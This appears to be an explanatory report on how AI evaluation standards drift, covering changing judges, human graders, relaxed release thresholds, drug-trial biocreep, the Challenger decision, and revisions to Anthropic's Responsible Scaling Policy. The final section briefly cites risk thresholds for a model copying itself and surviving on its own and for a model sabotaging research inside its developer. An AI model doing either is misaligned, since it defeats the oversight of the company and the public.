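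Singh and colleagues trained three open-weight models as judges using three methods: imitating GPT-4o's correct judgments, learning to prefer its correct judgments to its incorrect ones, and doing both at once. That gave nine judges trained on the older group's answers and nine trained on the newer group's.

On questions that were not in the training data, all nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The three models they were built from also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, before any training as judges. The average loss was about 3.5 points with or without that training. Most of the loss therefore probably came from newer models' answers being harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler, rather than from outdated training.

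Training judges on newer answers still raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points compared with training on older ones. The newer judges also remained usable on older answers, where their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of the older judges. A team that retrains its judge can therefore use the new judge to rescore stored answers from old releases and compare them with new releases.

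New questions caused larger losses than new answers. Singh and colleagues gave the judges new answers to questions from the judges' training data and to questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the most accurate judge fell from 81% to 71%. Training does seem to be the cause here, because the untrained models did about equally well on both sets. Refreshing a test set can therefore make a fine-tuned judge less accurate, and a team that checks its judge only on questions from the training data will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

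The study covers only maths, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and its "older" and "newer" groups differ in size and ability as well as age. The losses are therefore a poor guide to what a judge of chatbot conversations would lose in a year.

### Rewriting the judge's prompt as the cases change

Kleinkop and colleagues tried to restore a judge's agreement with people by repeatedly revising its prompt. They used German and English conversations with online-shop chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, and its error was the average gap between its scores and people's. To induce drift, the team abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214.

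The experiment used two judges, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. At six scheduled points, two of them after the shift, software used the human scores collected so far to look for a better prompt. In the simplest method, a stronger model wrote 12 new scoring rubrics, and the software tested them against the current one and kept the best. Other methods rewrote the instructions, added rules, or inserted example conversations with their human scores.

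The table gives the median error for some of these methods on one kind of stream, which Kleinkop and colleagues call Low-First:

| Judge and method | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, new rubrics | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| GPT, new instructions and examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, new rubrics | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
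| Gemma, examples only | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, new rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The judges with new rubrics were among the most accurate before the shift, but their error nearly doubled after it. Their prompts had probably become too specialised to the earlier mix. The original prompt, which nobody had tuned to that mix, handled the shift better. The published figures imply that the GPT judge's error with this prompt fell after the shift, from about 0.8 to 0.6. In another kind of stream it rose from about 0.5 to 0.75. A shift can therefore make a fixed judge look better or worse, depending on how accurately it scores the new cases.

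The first revision after the shift sometimes increased the judge's error. In a third kind of stream, a larger version of the rubric method raised the GPT judge's error from 1.10 to 1.33, more than twice the error with the original prompt. This probably happened because the software tested candidate prompts on cases from an earlier stage of the stream. At that revision, all the test cases predated the shift, so the software chose the prompt that worked best on the old mix. The last revision used test cases from before and after the shift, and the error fell to 0.44.

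Kleinkop and colleagues tried 12 combinations of judge and method on shifting streams. By the end, all 12 typically did better than the original prompt, though most beat it by less than they had before the shift.

The setups that gave the best value for money differed between judges. Kleinkop and colleagues first compared 23 setups on streams without a shift to find those that no other setup beat on both cost and accuracy. Only two qualified for both judges, and both used new rubrics. Gemma's most accurate setup used 18.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a larger version used 26.3 million without being more accurate. A team that changes its judge may therefore also need to change how it maintains the prompt.

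Kleinkop and colleagues tested the timing of prompt revisions only on the GPT judge. The software revised the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 or 50 cases passed a limit, rather than on a schedule. The most responsive setting reduced the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 but required more frequent revisions.

All these results assume that the software receives a human score for every case immediately. A programme that gets human scores for only a few cases, weeks later, would recover more slowly. Each revision also creates a new judge, so repairing the damage from dataset drift in this way introduces judge drift. After six revisions a programme could have used seven judges, and it would have to rescore its stored answers with the latest one before comparing releases.

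### Why high agreement can hide a new kind of failure

Teams usually look for problems in a judge by measuring raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even when the judge doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If people accept 96% of answers, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 96% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

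κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if the human and the judge kept their overall pass rates but handed out verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.

Suppose a human and a judge both check 1,000 answers from a support assistant. The human fails 100 of them. The judge catches 80 of those and wrongly fails 20 good answers, so the two agree on 96% of answers. Each passes 90%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.78.

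A year later, the assistant makes fewer of its old mistakes but has started to invent refund terms. The human now fails 40 answers out of 1,000. Of these, 25 have the old faults, and the judge catches 20 of them, the same proportion as before. The other 15 contain invented terms, and the judge passes them all because its prompt doesn't mention refunds.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
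| Both pass the answer | 880 | 940 |
| Both fail it | 80 | 20 |
| Only the human fails it | 20 | 20 |
| Only the judge fails it | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Raw agreement has not changed, although the judge misses every case of the new failure. Kappa has fallen sharply, but partly because failures have become rarer. If all 40 failures had been of the old kind and the judge had caught 32 of them, kappa would still have fallen to 0.68. A lower kappa is a reason to look at the disagreements, but it doesn't by itself show that the judge has become worse at spotting failures.

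The most direct check is to measure what share of each kind of failure the judge catches. To find new kinds, people have to read some of the answers that the judge passed, not only those it failed. In the example, a random sample of 100 passed answers would miss the invented refund terms about 20% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them less than 1% of the time.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement (where 100 is perfect agreement) on MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark for judges. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts when run again but were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

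### When the human standard moves

Agreement with people can also fall because the people have changed. Graders differ in severity, and as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, a grader's severity can drift over time. The *many-facet Rasch model* adds severity to the Rasch formula for test items. For a pass-or-fail verdict it is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b − λ))

where θ is the quality of the answer, b is how demanding the criterion is, and λ is the grader's severity. For example, if a grader of average severity would pass an answer 73% of the time, a grader who is one unit more severe would pass it only 50% of the time.

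Turnover among human graders can shift the standard even if each grader is consistent. If one of three graders leaves and the replacement typically scores a point higher than the one who left, the average human score rises by a third of a point, and an unchanged judge will seem to have become stricter. AI companies may be especially exposed to turnover. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that large testing companies have big pools of trained graders, many of whom make a career of grading, while AI developers often hire people for temporary projects.

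Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model to correct scores in an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen graders had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, rating each of four qualities from 1 to 7. Some graders were consistently harsh or lenient, and one was harsh and also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people.

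The new ranking is uncertain. Most graders scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh grader should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, with little effect on the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source, because a joint version did not work, and scores from separate fits may not be on the same scale. They describe the result as a proof of concept. The main lesson for a long-running programme is that graders, like test sets, need linking, so old and new graders have to score some of the same answers.

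### Criteria that change during grading

Graders may also change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic judges. A language model extracted names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the practitioners marked its outputs as good or bad.

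The criteria drifted in two ways. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some participants changed earlier grades.

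Shankar and colleagues conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs but cannot fully settle them beforehand, because grading is partly how they discover them. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the study doesn't show how far criteria move over months. It suggests, though, that each release with new kinds of output will give graders new reasons to revise their criteria.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. This keeps scores comparable but trains or tests the judge on grades the grader no longer believes. A programme can avoid this dilemma by letting graders revise the criteria between rounds and having them regrade the anchor set under the new criteria. If it also keeps the old grades, it can measure how much of a change in scores came from the new criteria.

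### How a national school test checks its graders

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has compared the performance of US school students over decades. Many of its questions need written answers, and in 2022 a team of 128 people scored about two million of them in mathematics alone. The National Center for Education Statistics, or NCES, which runs the test, checks these scorers in three ways:

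- A second person rescores a random sample of the current answers, about 5% in large assessments and 25% in small ones.
- Supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work.
- When a question returns from an earlier assessment, the current scorers also score a pool of old answers to it, and NCES compares the new scores with the old ones.

Only the last check can reveal that the whole team has become stricter or more lenient than its predecessors, because current scorers who have drifted together will still agree with each other. Assessments can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records a reading test for nine-year-olds in which scorers in 2020 rescored answers from 2012.

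Current scorers should agree with the old scores almost as often as the old scorers agreed with one another. NCES allows these two agreement rates to differ by up to 8% for simple questions and 10% for those with four or more points. It also expects kappa above 0.7 for simple questions and above 0.6 for the others, and investigates any question that falls short.

Agreement alone doesn't show which way the scores have moved. For that, NCES has used a t statistic, the average change in score divided by its standard error. Suppose scorers mark 400 old answers again, and the new scores are 0.04 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the changes. The standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so t is 1.6. Under the rule in NCES's *t statistics*, if t was above 1.5 or below −1.5, scoring stopped until the trainer and supervisor had decided what to do, usually to discuss answers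 with the scorers or retrain them. The rule raised a false alarm about 15% of the time. That rate is reasonable when an alarm leads to a discussion, but it would be too high if every alarm delayed a software release.

Changes in procedure can affect these checks too. NCES found that agreement between scorers on its writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007. The main reason was that scorers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups in 2002 but all worked alone in 2007.

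Drift can be small when scorers are well managed. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the scoring company Measurement Inc. of research on a school test, reports stable scoring in mathematics, slightly stricter scoring of short English answers, and mixed changes for essays. The combined effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. A team using temporary graders can't assume its own drift is as small.

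### A trap in choosing which old answers to rescore

Rescoring can also produce false evidence of drift when a team selects old answers by their old scores and then ignores that selection in the analysis. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed this for school tests in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*.

Suppose graders originally passed 90% of answers and failed 10%. New graders apply the same standard, but grading is noisy, so they pass 27% of the answers the old graders failed and fail 3% of those the old graders passed. The overall pass rate stays at 90%, because 27% of 10% and 3% of 90% are both 2.7%.

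Now suppose the team rescores 100 old failures and 100 old passes. The new graders change 27 answers from fail to pass and only three from pass to fail, so the pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to 62%. The t statistic is about 4.6, far beyond NCES's limit, although the standard has not changed. Raw agreement is also misleading, because it is 85% in the sample but about 95% in the full set.

Weighting each group by its share of the original answers gives the correct averages, but Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. They also note that the problem extends to automatic scoring, so it matters for anchor sets, which often contain far more bad answers than real use does. If the frozen scores came from a single noisy grader, a new grader or judge with the same standard could seem more lenient. Having several people agree on each frozen score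 reduces the noise that causes the problem.

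## How can an acceptance threshold be relaxed without anyone announcing it?

Threshold drift can lower a programme's standard even when its test set is sound and its judge is stable. Often nobody involved thinks of the change as lowering the standard.

### Editing the number, or the settings around it

The simplest way to relax a threshold is to change 80% to 78% in a configuration file. This is also the easiest change to discover, as long as the file has a version history that somebody reads.

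Most thresholds also depend on settings that get less attention. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate that estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by at least three percentage points. The gate blocks the release if that probability is 80% or more and sends less certain cases to a human reviewer. In simulations, starting human review at a probability of 40% instead of 50% reduced the number of worse versions that passed automatically. A team that raised this setting from 40% to 50% would relax its standard, but its documentation could still correctly list the tolerance as three points.

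### Comparing each release only with the last

Many teams accept a new release if it scores no more than a small amount below the current one. Suppose that amount is one percentage point and the original release scores 80%. If each of the next ten releases scores one point below the one before it, all ten pass and the last scores 70%. The team can detect this decline by also comparing each release with a fixed reference release. If every release must also score within three points of the original, the fourth new release fails at 76%.

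Accuracy can decline from release to release even when the test set is frozen. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a way to train a small language model on problems it generates itself, includes a gate that lets accuracy on a frozen set of general tasks drop by at most two points. If a team copied that rule but measured each drop from the previous release, accuracy could fall by 20 points over ten releases.

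A fixed reference can also become too easy to match. If releases improve from 80% to 90%, a rule that only limits the drop from the original to three points would let the next release fall to 77%. Limiting the drop from both the last release and the best release so far avoids this.

Losses can be even larger if the team rejects only releases that are "significantly worse". With 500 items and an 80% pass rate, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The difference between two such scores, from separate samples of items, has a standard error of about 2.5 points. At the usual 5% level, a release fails only if it scores at least about 4.2 points lower (1.645 standard errors). A release that is truly two points worse will pass about 80% of the time.

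Running both releases on the same items helps, because much of the chance variation from the choice of items cancels out. If the two releases get different results on 10% of the items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and a release fails once it scores 2.3 points lower. The rule still becomes easier to pass as the data get worse. If each release were tested on a separate sample of 100 items, a release could score nine points lower and pass, so a team could relax its standard just by shrinking its test set.

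The alternative is a *non-inferiority* test, which passes a release only if the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance. If D is the measured change in score, SE its standard error and ε the tolerance, the two rules are:

- No detected harm: pass if D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε
- Non-inferiority: pass if D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated both kinds of rule. In one setting, a new model was better in 31 categories but 2.2 points worse in another, where the tolerance was two points. With 512 items per category, the no-detected-harm rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. When the test included only the worse category, the no-detected-harm rule released it in 92.7% of trials. Adding categories made harm harder to detect because the rule applied a stricter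 significance level to each category to limit false alarms. The loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, so one such release would do little damage, but the losses could add up over a long series of releases.

The non-inferiority rule needs much more data. With a one-point tolerance, a team would need about 20,000 items per release to give an equally good release an 80% chance of passing. It would need about 6,000 if both releases answered the same items and their results differed on 10% of them. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small image classifiers, every proposed update failed because there were only 35 to 37 test images per class.

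A team with 500 test items may be tempted to widen the tolerance until its releases can pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) advises against this for drug trials. It tells companies to acknowledge that a trial cannot show what they want it to, rather than pick a margin because it is achievable.

Even a correct non-inferiority test allows small losses to add up over successive releases. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or capping the total loss, for example at three points across all future releases.

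### Biocreep

Medicine has the same problem with chains of comparisons. When an effective drug already exists, giving trial patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers instead try to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. In *Non-inferiority trials* (2003), D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan discussed the fear of *biocreep*, in which each slightly worse drug becomes the comparison for the next, until regulators approve one that is no better than a placebo.

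Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials. The first tested a drug against a placebo, and each later one required a new drug to keep at least half of the current drug's effect. Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Even in the worst of these settings, only 6% of chains approved a drug with almost no effect. The figure rose to 16.3% when the share of patients who could benefit from these drugs fell steadily over the chain. Larger trials only partly prevented this increase.

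New drugs were sometimes better than the old ones, so the standard of treatment usually went up and down rather than steadily declining. Ten losses in a row, as in the example above, is the worst case. But one of the riskier simulations resembles software development, where each release builds on the last. New drugs in that simulation were typically a little weaker than whichever drug was the current standard, and 23% of chains approved an ineffective drug. No chain in that setting did so when new drugs were instead typically a little weaker than the original drug.

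Evidence from real trials is more reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used these trials and found no evidence of biocreep (FDA Law Blog, *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, 2010). *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected the results of 63 trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, better than the old ones.

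Non-inferiority margins offer only weak protection, though. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to estimate how often a treatment that passes is worse than the old one. The median estimate was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse. Medicine may have avoided biocreep mainly because most new drugs were good, rather than because the tests were strict.

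Careless testing also makes non-inferiority easier to show, in AI evaluations as in drug trials. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Faulty test items have a similar effect in AI evaluations. If a fifth of the items are impossible for every system, a real gap of five points is measured as four.

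AI teams have a large advantage because they can usually run an old release alongside the new one on today's test. Drug researchers often have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials, and the simulated chains went wrong most often when that assumption was false. A team that relies on an old release's stored score is similarly assuming that its test set and judge haven't changed.

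An overestimated starting point also has opposite effects in the two fields. In the simulation, overestimating the first drug's effect made biocreep more likely because later drugs then looked better than they were. If an AI reference release scores high by luck, it is harder for later releases to stay within three points of that score.

### Redefining the evidence that counts

A team can keep both its threshold and its reference release but change which results it counts. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a release passes 395 of 500 items, or 79%. Twenty of the failures are timeouts. If the team classifies timeouts as infrastructure problems and excludes them, the score becomes 395/480, or 82.3%, and the release passes. The test server may cause some timeouts, but others may happen because the new release is slow.

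Counting the best of several runs has a smaller effect. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 points higher than a single run.

Testing many candidates and shipping any that passes can let unacceptable ones through, even under a strict rule. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced that figure to 3.0%.

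*The Frontier Must Grow* counts missing evidence against the release. If the harness fails during an attempt, the tested system gets no credit for that item, and a check that nobody ran counts as failed. This will sometimes reject a good release, but the team can repair the harness and test again instead of arguing over which failures to ignore.

### Exceptions, and the Challenger launch

A team can also approve a release that misses the threshold by granting an exception. Each exception may be reasonable, but exceptions add up if nobody cancels them. Suppose a programme requires 80% in each of ten categories and waives the requirement in one more category with each release. After five releases, half the categories have no minimum.

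The best-known study of this process concerns the US space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) explains how people at NASA came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, a gradual process in which departures from a standard come to seem normal.

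The engineers analysed the damage and tried repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It also waived its own requirements for the O-rings, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Each review compared the latest damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, rather than with the original design, so the amount that seemed acceptable grew.

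In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions convinced people that it was safe to fly. In Vaughan's account, they were not gambling recklessly. Their decisions went through formal flight reviews, and Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book stresses that nobody broke the rules. An audit that checked only whether people had followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

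The damage also didn't stand out. *System Effects*, a later paper by Vaughan, points out that many parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission. Similarly, a team used to seeing ten failed tests on every release may not notice when one of them becomes more serious.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) argues that AI companies face similar pressures. It emphasises how the burden of proof shifted at NASA, which had once required evidence that a flight was safe. By the time of the Challenger launch, people who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe. The two statistical rules differ in the same way. The non-inferiority rule requires evidence that a release is good enough, whereas the no-detected-harm rule approves it unless someone can show that it is worse.

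The comparison with AI has limits, several of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI system is a warning sign. People in AI safety are also more aware of these risks than NASA was. Studying a disaster can show how exceptions build up, but not how often they end badly, because people rarely write books about organisations whose exceptions did no harm.

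Another difference between ordinary product releases and shuttle launches is that a team can test a chatbot thousands of times before release and withdraw it if it performs badly. The shuttle is a better comparison for rare, severe failures, such as help with a dangerous weapon, where a long run of uneventful releases is weak evidence of safety.

### Judgement, and a scale that moves

In the programme that Maiorano describes, engineers decide what to do with a build that scores below a threshold but reaches at least 70% of it. For an 80% threshold, that means scores from 56% to just under 80%. If the engineers approve nearly every build they review, the effective threshold is 56%. If they approve only builds that miss by two points or less, it is 78%. The written rule is the same in both cases, so only a record of their decisions can show which standard they apply.

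FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) limits judgement by using two margins. A trial that misses the wider margin has not shown that the new drug has any effect, and the FDA would rarely accept such a result. The narrower margin sets how much of the old drug's benefit the new drug must keep, and the FDA may accept a near miss, such as a trial showing that the drug keeps at least 48% of the benefit instead of 50%. A release programme could likewise set a firm minimum and let people decide only within a narrow band above it.

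The threshold can also stay the same while easier questions or a more lenient judge raise the scores. Someone who checks only the recorded threshold won't find the problem.

### Tracking the threshold separately from the scores

A dated register of rules and exceptions makes most of these changes visible. Each entry needs more than the number. It also has to record how many runs count, how the team treats missing results, which release serves as the baseline and who can approve an exception. In this hypothetical register, the written threshold is 80% all year, 4% of items time out, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point:

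| Date | Decision | Had the team seen the affected release's results? | Score now needed under the January rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | One run, timeouts count as failures | No | 80% |
| March | The best of three runs counts | Yes | about 79% |
| June | Timeouts no longer count | Yes | about 76% |
| September | Managers may approve misses of up to two points | No | about 74% |

Each decision looks minor, but together they lower the standard by about six points. The last column is the most useful because it puts every change on the same scale. Exceptions belong in the register too, each with an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify the exception again before it can continue.

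A team can also apply a new rule to past releases and see which decisions change. Suppose it has stored results for 20 releases, of which it rejected five. If the new rule would have approved four of those five and rejected none of the other 15, the new rule is more lenient. If decisions change in both directions, the team may have changed which qualities it values rather than how strict it is. This check needs item-level results, because a rule about timeouts or categories can't be applied to an average score alone.

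If most past releases scored 95% or 60%, they would pass or fail as before under nearly any change to an 80% threshold. The team therefore needs reference releases near the boundary, ideally one that narrowly passed and one that narrowly failed. If the one that failed now passes, the standard has probably fallen, even if the written threshold is still 80%. A close result can also flip by chance, since a release with a true pass rate of 78% would score 80% or more on about one in seven fresh samples of 500 items. Applying the new rule to stored results avoids this noise, but it cannot show whether a new set of items is easier.

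The register also shows whether the team decided on each change before seeing the results. Drug regulators treat this order as essential. Under the FDA guidance, a trial has not shown non-inferiority if researchers chose the margin after learning its results. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages late changes because it is hard to prove that the results did not influence them.

### When lowering a threshold is right

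A lower threshold can sometimes give the same protection. Suppose a team wants at most a 5% chance of approving a system whose true pass rate is below 85%. With 100 test items, it needs a threshold of about 91% to allow for luck. With 1,000 items, about 87% is enough. If the team kept the old threshold after enlarging the test, it would reject good releases for no benefit.

The original threshold may also have been a mistake, for example because faulty items make it impossible to reach. Other thresholds have little reasoning behind them. D'Agostino and colleagues noted that they had never seen anyone use clinical judgement to set drug-trial margins, although international guidelines called for it. A company might propose a margin of 20% and the FDA 10%, and the discussion would then turn to statistics.

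Stronger safeguards elsewhere can also justify a looser threshold. Suppose a team allows a model to give harmful answers to up to 1% of risky requests, then adds a filter that blocks half of those answers. The model could now give harmful answers to 2% of risky requests without more harmful answers reaching users. This holds only if the filter blocks at least half of this model's harmful answers, even when people try to get around it, so the team has to test the model and filter together.

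Drug regulators disagree about a similar trade. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another advantage. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft, a company cannot widen the margin because of advantages it only expects. The agency prefers the company to demonstrate them in the trial and weigh them afterwards. The European approach suits AI releases better, because a team under pressure to ship can easily promise a safeguard that turns out to be weak.

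A team can also come up with any of these reasons after a release has failed. To tell a real revision from a relaxation made to fit a result, the team can ask someone who doesn't know the new release's score to set the threshold, using the old rule, the new evidence and the results of past releases. If that person chooses about the same threshold as the team, the evidence can explain the change. If they keep the old one, the team probably changed it to let the release through.

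If everyone already knows the score, the team can apply the new rule from the next release or retest the current release on new items. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that, after a failed test, teams keep the existing model, record the failure and treat any repaired version as a new attempt that needs new data.

This test can miss a slow trend in which each change may have a good reason but nearly all of them lower the standard. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at the timing of a long series of changes. If an organisation is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, its changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Barkett and colleagues say timing only partly distinguishes the two. In a market where some rival launches a model every few weeks, almost any change will come soon after a launch, so the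 register also needs to include the new information that prompted each change.

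## What does the record of AI companies' safety thresholds show?

Several AI developers publish safety policies with thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it, or hold it back. The policies are dated, so anyone can compare versions to see what changed.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

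Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision:

| Version | What moved | What was happening at the time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argued case replaced fixed tests, and the testing interval doubled to six months. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. | Anthropic had just missed a testing deadline by three days | Mixed |
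| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance | Seven weeks before it first used ASL-3 protections | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before it first used ASL-3 protections | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans replaced the promise to pause, and regular risk reports began | Two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold had become hard to rule out | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting |
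| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarified the AI research threshold | No release clearly depended on it | Looser than one reading of 3.0 |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside review | No release clearly depended on it | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | No release clearly depended on it | Unclear |
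| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold and promised to disclose redactions | One week before the cut-off date for its next risk report | Looser threshold, mixed on reporting |

The May 2026 change shows why some revisions are hard to classify. In 2025, the highest weapons threshold required a model to substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. The 2026 wording refers instead to a team with millions of dollars, which is a weaker attacker, so a less capable model might reach the threshold. But the model must also replace a world-leading specialist from designing a weapon to deploying it, which is harder than giving substantial help.

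### The promise to define the next level

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was to settle the next standard before there was commercial pressure to relax it.

Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that its thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. By then it had kept part of its original promise by describing some abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, but it had not published the tests that would warn that a model was approaching them.

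The change was public but easy to miss. Anthropic explained it in the changelog attached to the policy, but in the shorter summary of the revision on its website, the company described the new thresholds and promise without mentioning the old promise. When a journalist asked about the promise in May 2025, a spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog dates the decision to March 2025.

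### Fixed tests give way to argument

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the October 2024 revision as more flexible. Under the first version, the company ran tests it had specified in advance, whereas the revision required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

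Requiring a safety case is in principle stricter than setting a fixed test because, like a non-inferiority test, it puts the burden of proof on the company releasing the model. But a company that writes its own safety case also decides whether the case is good enough, whereas a fixed test can produce a result the company doesn't want.

The same revision downgraded one trigger, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own. This ability had originally required ASL-3 protections, but it now required only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had first chosen justified ASL-3.

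Anthropic also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version. One round of tests was three days late, and the new policy extended the interval from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. Another shortfall involved the requirement that tests give warning while models were still a factor of six below a threshold in effective computing power. Anthropic found that nobody could predict such a margin with confidence and replaced the figure with an informal estimate. The case for this second change is stronger, because a rule that nobody can follow gives no protection, whereas a three-day delay is weak evidence that the interval should double.

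### A footnote about insiders

ASL-3 includes security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Before 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, from the attackers it covered. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

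Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that a biological or chemical catastrophe would most likely require many people to have unguarded access to a model, and that a widely shared jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) could provide this more easily than a theft. The ASL-3 threshold for AI research was mainly about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft either.

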